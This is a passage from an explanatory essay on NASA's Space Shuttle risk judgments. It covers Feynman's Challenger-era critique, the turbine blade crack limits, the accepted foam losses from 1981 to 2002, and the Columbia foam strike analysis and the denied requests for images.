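The 24 safe flights could not settle whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk of losing a shuttle. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79 percent chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, and was almost certain if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers claimed. The run was therefore only slightly better evidence for the managers' estimate than for the engineers'. To support 1 in 100,000 from the flight record alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

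Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, looked at nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket, because many of those failures came from new designs. With special care in choosing and inspecting parts, he thought NASA might get below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. These figures were for one rocket, and the Shuttle had two boosters, so he doubled the risk.

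NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had not carried people. In a February 1985 document about planetary missions that would carry a plutonium power supply, they wrote that the Shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman wondered whether this meant it was close to 1 or ought to be. They also wrote that crewed programs relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities, and that crewed flight had historically been very successful. Feynman replied that they could hardly reject the historical record as a measure of reliability and then appeal to history themselves. He also asked why, if judgment was to replace statistics, the engineers' judgment differed so much from the managers'.

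Engineers and managers were less clearly divided over the Shuttle's main engines. NASA's managers again put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, closer to the managers' estimate than to the 1 or 2 in 100 that an independent engineer advising NASA thought reasonable. Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300.

Feynman made a rough estimate of the engines' risk and showed where each part of it came from. The engines had run for a total of about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Since an engine ran for about 500 seconds on a mission, this came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved.

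NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the program in 2011 and lost two of them, or about 1 in 68. That rate is much closer to the estimate working engineers had given Feynman than to the managers' figure.

### How a cracked blade stopped counting as a failure

The main engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, but Feynman examined them to find out whether NASA had relaxed its standards for them as it had for the O-rings in the boosters. He found that it had done much the same with the turbine blades of the high-pressure fuel turbopump.

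Under the original rule, which NASA seems to have taken from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an engine could be certified for a given running time only if two sample engines each ran twice that long without failing. NASA at first expected to certify engines for 10 missions, so each sample had to last for 20. Feynman saw a weakness in even this rule. If two samples lasted but several others failed early, the early failures might be more typical, and the cautious limit would be half the life of the engines that failed early.

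Crews replaced pumps and other major parts so often that testing a whole engine made little sense. NASA therefore applied the rule to components and stopped insisting on 10 missions. Then engineers began to find cracks in the pump's second-stage blades. They found three cracked blades after 1,900 seconds in one case and none after 4,200 seconds in another, although runs of that length usually produced some.

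Blades crack sooner at higher power. Previous flights had mostly run the engines at the 104 percent setting, and NASA planned to use 109 percent, full power, for heavier payloads. Engineers supposed from some data on the blade material that cracks took about twice as long to form at 104 percent, so they divided time at that setting by two to get "equivalent" seconds at full power. Nobody had studied how much uncertainty this introduced. The earliest cracks had appeared at 1,375 equivalent seconds.

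NASA then set the limit for all second-stage blades at 1,375 equivalent seconds. When somebody objected that the limit no longer included a factor of two, the answer was that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking. Half of that is 1,900, so a limit of 1,375 looked conservative.

Feynman thought the people who accepted this had fooled themselves. They had relied on a single good turbine, although two others that had run for at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. They had also raised the limit from half the tested time to all of it. Engineers had found the cracks at 1,375 seconds, but the cracks could have formed at any time after the previous inspection, at 1,100 seconds, when the blades were sound. Later experiments produced cracks as early as 1,150 seconds, and about two thirds of the blade sets that ran past 1,375 seconds had cracked.

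If NASA had halved the time at the last clean inspection, the limit would have been 550 seconds. A 500-second mission at 104 percent used up about 250 of those seconds, so the blades could have flown two missions instead of five. Feynman noted that one of Challenger's engines would be very close to the 1,375-second limit by the end of the flight, which made it important to keep the limit high.

Finally, NASA's engine program changed its definition of failure. The FAA counted a crack as a failure because a cracked blade can usually run for a while before it breaks, and ignoring that extra time makes the real safety factor larger than two. NASA's program now counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by this definition no engine had failed. It treated cracking as a maintenance problem. Technicians would inspect the blades and replace any that had cracked, and a blade with no visible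 crack was supposed to last at least one more mission.

Feynman wrote that this argument "may in fact be true," but he asked how anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough. Three engines had run for about 3,000 equivalent seconds with a few cracked blades, and none of the blades had broken. The formula for safe flights gives an upper bound of 63 percent on the chance of failure for three successes out of three. That overstates the danger for a single mission, since these runs were several times as long, but three engines were still a very small sample. By 1986 engineers had reshaped the blades, treated their surface and insulated them, and the new blades had not cracked so far.

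### When damage can be acceptable

Feynman's concession that a cracked turbine blade may be safe weakens his bridge analogy, because it means a crack alone cannot prove that there is no safety factor. Aircraft engineers rely on this in damage-tolerant design, where they assume that a part will contain cracks and plan for them.

Suppose an inspector can reliably find a crack once it is a tenth of an inch long, and the part can carry its greatest expected load until the crack reaches two inches. If tests show that the crack needs at least 10,000 flights to grow that much, the airline can inspect the part every 5,000. A crack just too small to find at one inspection will be easy to find at the next, at least 5,000 flights before it becomes dangerous. The airline has a safety factor of two on time even though the part is damaged, and engineers can explain how they derived that factor.

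According to Feynman, the FAA was considering new rules that would give engine makers credit for the time a crack takes to grow. The makers would have to analyze the growth very carefully, using known models, within a known range of experience and with thoroughly tested materials. He thought the Shuttle's engines met none of these conditions.

The O-rings came closest to meeting the requirement that a damaged part still be able to do its job. In the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, Mulloy cited 27 full-scale seal tests with damaged rings or grooves. He also recalled perhaps ten hot-gas tests with 0.125 inch of erosion. These tests were real evidence, and Feynman gives them little credit in his essay. But the 27 tests were run at ordinary temperatures, and in at least some tests the ring was about 10 inches across,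 compared with 12 feet on the booster.

Engineers could not predict O-ring erosion nearly as well as fatigue cracks in aircraft parts. A fatigue crack typically grows a little on each flight, so engineers can follow it. Gas burned an O-ring within a fraction of a second, and the amount of damage depended on a hole in the putty that nobody had measured. The formula for predicting erosion could be wrong by a factor of two, and it did not apply if the ring failed to seal.

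Inspection could not make up for this. A mechanic who checks a wing for dangerous cracks is checking the same wing that will fly again. Thiokol's engineers could open a used joint and learn what had happened to its ring, but the next Shuttle flew with other rings and other holes in its putty. Technicians could check before launch that a ring held pressure, but the leak check could itself make the holes that caused erosion.

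A part can sometimes do without inspection if it has enough spare material. Erosion in the booster was not always a sign of a failed design, because the nozzle's lining burned away during every firing and its designers had made it thick enough to allow for that. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that after engineers found very unusual erosion in the nozzle on STS-8, NASA assigned a team to solve the problem.

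In effect, Thiokol's managers treated the O-ring like the nozzle lining, as something that could safely lose part of its thickness. That might have been sound if they had known the deepest burn to expect and had kept a generous safety factor above it. The rings would also have had to stay within the tested conditions, but on 28 January 1986 they were more than 20 degrees colder than on any earlier flight.

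## 1981–2002: foam loss goes from forbidden to accepted

The External Tank's designers worried from the beginning that foam might come off, whereas the booster's designers had not expected its O-rings to burn. The Shuttle's written requirements prohibited foam loss.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted two of these rules. The stricter one prohibited debris from the tank's "critical zone" on the launch pad or during ascent, except for material that normally wore away as the air heated it. The other rule covered the whole Shuttle and its ground equipment. Engineers had to prevent ice or debris from coming off if it would endanger the crew, the vehicle or the mission, or "adversely impact turnaround operations", meaning the work of preparing an Orbiter for its next flight.

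NASA's managers later defended foam loss by calling it a turnaround problem, but their own rule also prohibited debris that caused a lot of repair work between flights.

The tiles and wing panels had an impact limit of 0.006 foot-pounds, so they depended on these rules. If foam came off in larger pieces, NASA would have to stop the shedding or make the Orbiter much tougher, and by 2003 it had done neither.

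### The first flights

Debris hit Columbia on the first Shuttle flight, STS-1, in April 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. Engineers said afterward that they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had known about the "debris shower" in advance.

On STS-7, launched on 18 June 1983, a 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp, the first known loss of foam from that ramp. NASA recorded an In-Flight Anomaly, and the Orbiter's managers closed it by reporting that technicians had repaired the tiles. The repairs made the Orbiter fit to fly again but did not address foam loss from the next tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing in the readiness papers about correcting the foam.

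At the Challenger hearings in 1986, Shuttle program manager Arnold Aldrich described a series of four or five tanks that had lost pieces of foam as large as a foot by half a foot and damaged an Orbiter's underside. He offered this as an example of good risk management, because engineers had used a camera to trace the damage to the tank and Rockwell had been cautious about which repairs were acceptable. NASA engineers later blamed defective resin in the tank's insulation for damage on four flights before the Challenger accident, probably the ones Aldrich described.

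### STS-27R

The most serious warning before the Columbia accident involved debris from a booster rather than the tank. On 2 December 1988, Atlantis launched on STS-27R, a secret military mission. About 85 seconds after launch, the debris struck its right side.

The next day, mission control asked the crew to inspect the heat shield with a television camera on the robot arm. *Legendary commander tells story of shuttle's close call* (Harwood, 2009) reported that the commander, Robert Gibson, remembered thinking "we are going to die" when he saw the damage. Because of military secrecy, the crew could send only encrypted video, at about one frame every three seconds. Engineers on the ground decided they were looking at lights and shadows. Mission control told Gibson that the damage was no worse than on other flights, without explaining why it thought so. Gibson did not believe this, but he did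 not press the point.

During re-entry, Gibson watched a gauge that showed the position of the control surfaces on the wings. If the right wing began to burn through, the extra drag would show up first on that gauge. He expected this to give him at least 60 seconds to tell mission control what he thought of its analysis.

Atlantis landed safely, and NASA set up a review team. The team's *STS-27R OV-104 Orbiter TPS Damage Review Team Summary Report Volume I* (1989) counted 707 damage sites, 298 of them more than an inch across. Gibson's later memory of "more than 700 shredded tiles", quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Space Shuttle Astronauts Tell All* (2024), matches the number of hits, not the number of tiles. Earlier flights had averaged just over eight large hits on the Orbiter's right side, and the team put the damage to Atlantis's right side 50 standard deviations above that average.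 The left side had only two large hits.

One tile was missing, and heat had partly melted the thick aluminum plate beneath it, which held an antenna. Gibson told the Columbia investigators that without the plate, the heat might have burned through.

The review team concluded that insulation from the nose cap of the right booster had probably caused the damage. The evidence was mostly circumstantial because NASA did not recover nose caps from the ocean, but inspectors had found a piece of the same material stuck in Atlantis's insulation. NASA was already changing to a stronger material, made under better controls, and it closed the anomaly on that basis before the next flight.

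This was a sensible remedy for the nose cap, and the 50 standard deviations support treating the source of the debris as unusual. But a missing tile is equally dangerous whether booster insulation or tank foam knocks it off, and NASA's review team understood this. The team warned that large debris could lead to Criticality 1 conditions, and found a "general lack of awareness" of how easily debris could damage the tiles. It recommended better damage records, more cameras, and design changes to eliminate debris, and thought the tank in particular could be improved. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA did not improve its monitoring of tile damage.

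Wayne Hale, a former flight director and Shuttle program manager, agreed with Gibson that STS-27R had been a close call. But he told Harwood it was interesting that the heat shield could take so much damage and survive. His point holds for the hundreds of damaged tiles that stayed in place. Where one tile came off, however, an antenna plate protected Atlantis, although it had not been put there to resist heat.

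### Four labels in four years

Between 1990 and 1993, NASA recorded several foam losses as In-Flight Anomalies and gave a different reason for closing almost every one. The table is based on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account. The "intertank" is the section of the External Tank between its oxygen and hydrogen tanks.

| Flight | Foam lost | Damage to the Orbiter | How NASA closed the record |
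|---|---|---|---|
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Five intertank patches, 6 to 28 inches across, the largest reaching into the left bipod ramp | 111 hits underneath, 13 of an inch or more | Air pockets under the foam; technicians made vent holes |
| STS-35, December 1990 | About ten patches where the intertank meets the hydrogen tank | More than average underneath | "Not a safety-of-flight concern" |
| STS-42, January 1992 | Two intertank patches, 8 to 12 inches across | 159 hits | Still open at the next launch; later "unexplained" or "isolated" |
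| STS-50, June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece of the left bipod ramp | A gouge in the tiles 9 inches long, 4.5 wide and 0.5 deep | "Accepted flight risk" and "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| STS-56, April 1993 | Foam from the intertank and near the bipod | A large area of tile damage | "In-family" |

After STS-32R, engineers believed that gas trapped under the foam had built up pressure and popped it loose, so they poked small holes to let the gas out. Experiments for the Columbia investigators later suggested that other mechanisms also contributed. After STS-35, the tank's managers said that damage to the heat shield had not increased, although inspectors had found more damage than usual on the Orbiter's underside.

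On STS-50, tile damage covered a larger area than on any earlier Shuttle flight. Two days before the next launch, NASA's Integration Office, which dealt with problems involving more than one part of the Shuttle, called the damage an accepted risk. In Integration Hazard Report 37, the office noted that the gouge was shallow and again blamed poor venting. The External Tank Project at Marshall closed its own record of the event by concluding that lost foam was not a safety issue.

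Neither label fits the record well. An accepted risk was supposed to be unlikely to recur, and this was the third known loss from the same ramp. Four months later, an 8-by-4-inch corner of the ramp came off on STS-52, and a smaller piece broke off on STS-62 in 1994. Nobody at NASA noticed either loss until 2003, when the Columbia investigators asked the agency to review its old pictures.

By STS-56, NASA managers were describing foam debris as "within experience base", the same phrase they had used for O-ring erosion in 1985. That experience already included a nine-inch gouge on STS-50.

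The wings had been damaged too. In March 1992, Atlantis returned from STS-45 with two gouges in a carbon panel on the front edge of the right wing, the larger measuring 1.9 by 1.6 inches. NASA closed the record as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris" (space junk). Safety staff were still concerned two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests found traces of steel, aluminum and titanium in the panel but did not identify their source. The gouges showed that a panel could be hit hard enough to damage it, but not that foam was responsible.

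Sally Ride, who served on both accident investigations, gave an explanation in April 2003 (Harwood, 2003, *External tank experts recount two decades of debris shedding*). She said tile damage had been a "huge concern" in the Shuttle's early years, but in almost every case it turned out to need only repairs. People got used to making them and eventually came to think of the damage as a repair problem.

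### The 1990 study of the tiles

NASA also had an estimate of how dangerous tile damage was. After Challenger, it asked Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, to study a part of the Shuttle. According to *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (Ruvinsky, 2003), she chose the tiles because she expected NASA to work the O-rings "to death" and wanted to look for what might cause the next accident. She and a graduate student, Paul Fischbeck, delivered their report in December 1990.

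Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1994), in *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle*, explained the method. They divided the Orbiter's surface into zones and estimated four probabilities for each:

1. A tile comes loose, because debris hits it or because it was badly glued.
2. Neighboring tiles then come off as well.
3. Heat burns through the gap, given its final size.
4. The burn-through destroys something the Orbiter needs to survive.

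An accident requires the whole sequence, so a tile is most dangerous where all four probabilities are fairly high. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck concluded that tile failure would destroy an Orbiter on about 1 flight in 1,000. They attributed about 40 percent of this risk, or roughly 1 flight in 2,500, to debris and the rest to tiles that came loose for other reasons. About 15 percent of the tile area accounted for 85 percent of the risk.

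The ranking was probably more useful than the total risk estimate of 1 in 1,000, which rested on limited data and simple assumptions and could have been quite different from the true risk. The study also covered only tiles, and the foam that destroyed Columbia hit a carbon panel. Paté-Cornell said in 2003 that the study was a risk analysis, not a prediction. Still, it gave managers who read it a reason to ask where foam was likely to strike and to stop treating all dent repairs alike.

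NASA's centers responded differently to the report. Paté-Cornell told Stanford Magazine (*Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster*, 2003) that managers at Kennedy, which had funded the work, ran special tests on the most critical tiles. She heard that Marshall had strengthened the foam's attachment, and was told that Johnson saw no reason in the report to change how technicians maintained the tiles. In May 1993 a NASA risk manager wrote to the two researchers that their work was important and described a long-term effort to use such methods. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fully used the researchers' findings.

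NASA developed a new tile coating that made tiles about 6 to 20 times as resistant to impacts. Technicians installed at least 772 of these tiles around the engines and on the flap at the back of the Orbiter. But the new tiles conducted heat too well to replace the ones covering most of the Orbiter's underside.

### STS-87 and the return to normal

Columbia returned from STS-87 in late 1997 with 308 debris hits. Of these, 109 were more than an inch across, compared with an average of about 31 that size. Popcorn-sized bits of foam had come off the panels where the boosters attached to the tank. This time NASA classified the damage as "out of family" and investigated.

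Engineers traced part of the problem to a new chemical used to make the foam. NASA had adopted it to reduce its use of gases that harm the ozone layer. Workers still used the old chemical for foam they sprayed by hand, including the bipod ramps. Foam had always shed a few small pieces, but the new foam shed them earlier in the ascent. NASA left the anomaly open over the next nine flights while the tank project thinned the foam on the panels and added vent holes.

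After the tenth flight, STS-101, the program's managers decided that shedding from the panels had fallen to an "acceptable level" and closed the anomaly. They had succeeded in reversing an unusual increase, but they judged success against the usual amount of damage, even though the requirements still allowed none.

At a hearing in April 2003, Scott Hubbard, one of the Columbia investigators, pointed out that the average had stayed roughly flat for over 20 years. According to Harwood, Hubbard wondered whether the foam itself was the problem. Scott Sparks, a tank engineer at Marshall, thought the main problem was spraying foam over bolts and awkward shapes. He added that the people who insulated the tank had probably not been in the room when others designed it.

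### STS-112 becomes an "action"

On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds after Atlantis lifted off on STS-112, a 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the left bipod ramp broke away. It missed the Orbiter and hit the ring that joined the left booster to the tank, leaving a dent in the ring's foam about four inches wide and three inches deep.

NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it had noticed. The Program Requirements Control Board, chaired by Shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, rejected the recommendation. It instead assigned the External Tank Project an "action" to find the cause and propose a remedy. NASA was supposed to close an anomaly before the next launch, but an action required only an answer by a given date. The board set the deadline for 5 December, after the planned 10 November launch of the next mission,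 STS-113.

James Halsell, an astronaut who had managed launch preparations at Kennedy, defended the decision at the April 2003 hearing. He said that nothing about STS-112 had invalidated the reasons for accepting the risk of foam loss, and that NASA had not moved "up and to the right" on its risk matrix, which plots a problem's likelihood against the harm it would do. Harwood reported that tank engineers had looked for anything different about the STS-112 tank and found nothing to suggest a problem with later ones.

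Halsell's argument would have been reasonable if NASA had known how large the accepted risk was. But Hazard Report 37 relied on an explanation from 1992, even though foam had kept coming off since then, and nobody updated the report after STS-112. NASA had no procedure for revising a hazard report when an anomaly occurred. If the original risk estimate was too low, finding that nothing had changed would not correct it.

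At the same hearings, an investigator asked Sparks and Lee Foster, another Marshall tank engineer, whether they had ever thought a piece of foam could be big enough to damage a Shuttle severely. "The answer is yes," Foster said, and Sparks agreed. Harold Gehman, who chaired the investigation, thought anything hitting a heat shield with no backup ought to count as an In-Flight Anomaly.

### The case for flying STS-113

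On 31 October 2002, Jerry Smelser, the External Tank program manager, presented the foam loss at the Flight Readiness Review for STS-113. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reproduced his two slides. Smelser's case for flying included these points:

- Workers were building the bipod ramps as they had since STS-54, and nobody had changed the design, process or equipment over the last 60 tanks.
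- The workers each had more than 20 years' experience and used approved methods.
- The Orbiter had not suffered "Safety of Flight" damage from lost foam in 112 flights, including three known to have lost bipod foam.
- The chance of losing ramp foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights".

The first point was false, because NASA had changed the ramp's design beginning with the 76th tank, and STS-112 had flown with the 115th. Even if true, it would have been a weak argument, because engineers should expect an unchanged ramp that has shed foam to do so again. The workers' experience was no more reassuring, because equally experienced people had built the ramp that broke on STS-112. The Columbia investigators pointed out that Smelser could have described the chance of foam loss with equal accuracy as "just as high" as before.

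The headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the foam would stay on. The investigators called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". The office had counted losses over the 61 flights up to STS-112, starting just after the loss on STS-50, which left out all three earlier losses. It had also treated the left and right ramps alike, although no one had ever seen the right one lose foam. The office probably based its figure on one loss from 122 ramps, which gives a 99.2 percent chance of no loss.

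Correcting these choices makes a large difference:

| What counts | Losses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both ramps, 61 flights | 1 in 122 | 0.8% |
| Left ramp only, 61 flights | 1 in 61 | 1.6% |
| Left ramp, every loss known in October 2002 | 4 in 111 | 3.6% |
| Left ramp, flights with usable pictures, after the 2003 search | 7 in 72 | 9.7% |

The investigators used the last row, which gives about 10 percent. In the first three rows, a flight without a picture of the ramp counts as a flight without a loss. Five of the seven losses were on Columbia. The investigators at first suspected that NASA had missed an obvious trend, but they concluded that the cameras probably explained the pattern. Columbia had carried a camera facing the tank since its early flights, and NASA had pictures of the ramp from 26 of its 28 missions, compared with 14 of Discovery's 30.

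The 72 flights include Columbia's last flight. Without it, the rate is 6 in 71, or about 8.5 percent, so the conclusion hardly depends on hindsight. At 10 percent per flight, NASA had about a 1 in 5 chance of losing ramp foam at least once on its next two missions.

### Which flights count as evidence

Smelser's figure of 112 safe flights sounds more convincing. (The correct number was 111, because NASA did not fly its missions in numerical order.) After n flights without a loss, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of loss per flight is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 2.6 percent for 112 flights. The record therefore could not rule out foam destroying a Shuttle on one flight in every 38.

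But Smelser also wanted to show that losing foam was harmless, and the evidence for that has to come from flights that lost ramp foam and came back, not from flights on which the ramp stayed intact.

| Flights that lost bipod foam and returned | Number | 95% upper bound on the chance of losing the Shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Known to NASA in October 2002 | 4 | 53% |
| Known after the 2003 search | 6 | 39% |
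| Likely total, if unphotographed flights lost foam as often | About 9 | 28% |

These are upper bounds, and engineers also had reason to expect a lower risk, because foam is light and most pieces would miss anything critical. But the flight record alone was not enough to rule out a chance of more than one in four that losing ramp foam would destroy the Shuttle.

If the ramp lost foam on a tenth of flights and a quarter of those losses were fatal, foam would destroy a Shuttle on about 2.5 percent of all flights. That is just below the 2.6 percent figure, and a run of 112 safe flights would not have been very surprising even at that rate.

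At the review, NASA's head of safety examined Smelser's argument and Hazard Report 37. The participants eventually agreed to call foam loss an accepted risk rather than "not a safety-of-flight issue". This label was more cautious because it acknowledged a threat, but NASA did not change the tank as a result. Managers signed the certificate for STS-113. It launched at night, so no pictures show whether its ramp lost foam.

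Halsell remembered a discussion of "considerable length", but the investigators wrote that managers had accepted the argument with little question. Linda Ham, a senior Shuttle manager who attended the review, told Dittemore in an email the following January that the rationale was "lousy then and still is".

### 19 February 2004

While NASA was deciding what to do about the foam, its managers were also trying to meet a deadline of 19 February 2004, when the Shuttle was due to carry a section called Node 2 to the International Space Station. Node 2 would complete the core of the American part. The station was over budget and behind schedule, and missing the date risked losing NASA political support for expanding it.

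According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the date was realistic when NASA chose it in 2001. Delays then used up the spare time. By late summer 2002, NASA needed to fly ten missions in less than 16 months, and one of its four Orbiters was in long-term maintenance.

Headquarters sent managers a screensaver with a clock counting down to the target date. Every month, the Shuttle and station managers briefed NASA head Sean O'Keefe on how many days of "margin" remained in the schedule, which usually took up more than half of their slides. No one tracked foam loss in a comparable way, and the investigators found that NASA had failed to analyze the trend properly.

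Managers planned to recover lost days by working through holidays, adding a third shift at Kennedy, and reducing some testing. In December 2002 they estimated that Node 2 would most likely launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but they kept the February target. One employee told the investigators that people did not want the schedule to affect their decisions, but that "subconsciously" it probably did.

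Several of NASA's senior managers told the investigators that there had definitely been no undue pressure. Employees in both programs disagreed, and some feared that the schedule might compromise safety. The investigators concluded that the weight of evidence supported the employees.

Some evidence supported the senior managers. In the summer of 2002, NASA grounded every Shuttle after engineers found cracks in the fuel-line liners, even though this used up scarce time. The deadline did not stop managers from acting on a problem they regarded as dangerous. They were less likely to delay a launch for foam loss, because after years of seeing foam anomalies closed, they had come to regard it as a repair problem.

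Another reason to launch STS-113 promptly was that it was bringing home a space station crew who would exceed their 180-day limit in orbit if the flight slipped beyond early December. The investigators found only that the Node 2 date "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions about STS-112.

The tank project's deadline for explaining the foam loss on STS-112 slipped from 5 December until after the planned return of STS-107, so NASA would fly two missions before getting an explanation. Because the loss was classed only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to raise it at the readiness review for STS-107, and the review documents contain no discussion of it. Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and about 82 seconds later foam from the left bipod ramp struck its wing.

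## 2003: the foam strike on Columbia and its investigation

Columbia was already in orbit when NASA learned that foam had hit it. On 17 January, the morning after launch, engineers reviewing launch footage at Marshall saw a large piece of debris come off near the left bipod ramp and shatter against the left wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, none of NASA's five long-range tracking sites had a clear view of the impact. Two missed it, one lost track of Columbia, one recorded blurry images because its lens was badly maintained, and one showed only the top of the wing. The engineers saw no fragments pass over the top of the wing, so they concluded that the debris had struck below the wing's front edge.

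The group reviewing the launch footage had never seen such a large piece of foam hit an Orbiter so late in its ascent. Its leader, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, then a Shuttle manager at Kennedy, whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit.

Some managers were much less worried. That afternoon, a technical manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most Shuttle operations, wrote in an email that the carbon panels on the wing were "extremely resilient." By 4:30 p.m., before any analysis had started, senior managers had decided it could wait until after the holiday weekend.

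United Space Alliance initially classified the strike as "out of family". Under NASA's procedures, engineers should then have formed a "Tiger Team", with set checklists and Shuttle managers in charge. Instead, they became a Debris Assessment Team, with a deadline of 24 January but no manager directing the work. Boeing's analysts still worked through the weekend.

### What Crater calculated

The analysts estimated that the debris was about 20 inches long and had hit the wing at about 750 feet per second, or 511 miles per hour. To find out how deeply it might have dug into the tiles, they used a Boeing program called Crater, which was based on this equation:

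depth = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ_P^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ_T^(1/6))

L, d and ρ_P are the length, thickness and density of the debris. V is the part of its speed directed into the tile, and V\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. Engineers devised the original equation in 1966 to estimate damage from tiny meteoroids and adapted it to Shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. Like Thiokol's erosion formula, it depended on test data.

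The test pieces were no larger than 3 cubic inches, and engineers had fired them only at single tiles. The Columbia investigators' best estimate for the foam was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. At the time, the larger of Boeing's two estimates put it at 20 by 16 by 6 inches, 640 times the volume of the largest test piece.

| Quantity | Range engineers had tested or validated | Columbia's foam |
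|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Thickness | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length ÷ thickness | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The foam's shape, density and speed were within the permitted range, but its size was not. In the equation, if those three quantities stay the same, the depth of the hole is proportional to the thickness of the debris. A 6-inch piece should therefore dig three times as deep as a 2-inch piece, but engineers had not tested foam that large because they did not believe such debris could hit an Orbiter. The last foam tests were in 1999, seven years after the large foam loss on STS-50.

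Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminum beneath them to the heat of re-entry. The Debris Assessment Team discounted the prediction partly because Crater had predicted deeper holes than the engineers found in small-scale tests, so they regarded it as conservative. They also discounted it because the equation did not account for the dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which was much stronger than the rest.

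The dense layer was a sound physical reason to expect less damage, although nobody had shown that it would stop a piece this large. The argument that Crater was conservative was weaker because it depended on Crater still overestimating damage at 400 times the tested volume. The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here. Boeing had just moved this work from California to Houston, and the engineer did not consult the more experienced analysts in California.

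The team may nevertheless have been right about the tiles. After the accident, investigators fired foam at a tile-covered landing gear door and found insignificant damage at angles below 20 degrees. In flight, foam would have hit that door at about 5 degrees.

### Tiles, ice and the carbon wing edge

The front edge of the wing was curved, so debris that would only graze the underside could hit the edge at closer to 20 degrees. The edge panels were brittle carbon shells, and the damage depended partly on how the panels and their supports moved together. Results for soft tiles were therefore of little use in predicting whether a panel would break.

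For the panels, Boeing had a formula similar to Crater. Engineers had developed it to work out how thick a panel had to be, at a time when they considered ice the only realistic threat. They had checked it in 1984 by firing cylinders of ice 0.875 inch across and 3.75 inches long. The formula predicted that debris hitting a panel at any angle above 15 degrees would penetrate it. In one of the team's possible flight paths, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees.

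The team dismissed this prediction too, reasoning that foam is less dense than ice and therefore would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees. But one of the ice cylinders would have weighed little more than an ounce, while 1,200 cubic inches of foam weighed about 1.67 pounds, so at the same speed the foam would carry more than 20 times the energy. The foam's low density therefore did not prove that the panel was safe. The extra energy does not prove that the foam would break a panel, because foam crushes on impact and spreads its force over a larger area.

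Some engineers were uncomfortable with this reasoning, but the team did no further analysis of the panels. It concentrated on the twelve of the foam's possible flight paths that ended at tiles.

### Three requests for pictures

The team's engineers agreed that they could not make a reliable estimate without better pictures. On 21 January Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, passed on their interest in getting them to Lambert Austin, who headed Shuttle systems integration at Johnson. Austin then asked the Defense Department what it would take to photograph Columbia.

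The team also asked its NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, to request outside help. Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the heat shield, emailed the manager of Johnson's Shuttle engineering office to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg)" for it. Because he went through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, Shuttle managers treated the request as something engineers wanted but the mission didn't need.

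On 22 January, Hale acted on Page's request from five days earlier and asked a military representative to start planning to photograph Columbia. Austin told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, about the inquiries. She asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said they knew of none. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known that the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures, but she never asked its members.

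Ham and other managers gave several reasons for not pursuing the pictures. Turning Columbia to show its wing would interrupt experiments, and they believed earlier pictures had been too coarse to show small areas of damage. According to notes the investigators obtained, Ham also said NASA could do nothing even if it saw something. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military could photograph, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had asked about the pictures' likely quality or cost.

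The team heard that it would have to show a "mandatory need" for images, a term nobody had defined. The engineers wanted the images to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but apparently had to show that it was dangerous before they could get them. Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed a printed copy to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers.

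The next day a mission operations representative offered to pursue the pictures through her own office. Rocha declined because he expected that the same managers would have to approve the request. She raised his concern with flight director LeRoy Cain anyway, but Cain checked with a colleague and declared the matter "a dead issue".

On 29 January William Readdy, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, agreed to accept a Defense Department offer to photograph Columbia, but only at low priority and without interfering with other work, and no pictures were taken.

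### Earlier foam losses as reassurance

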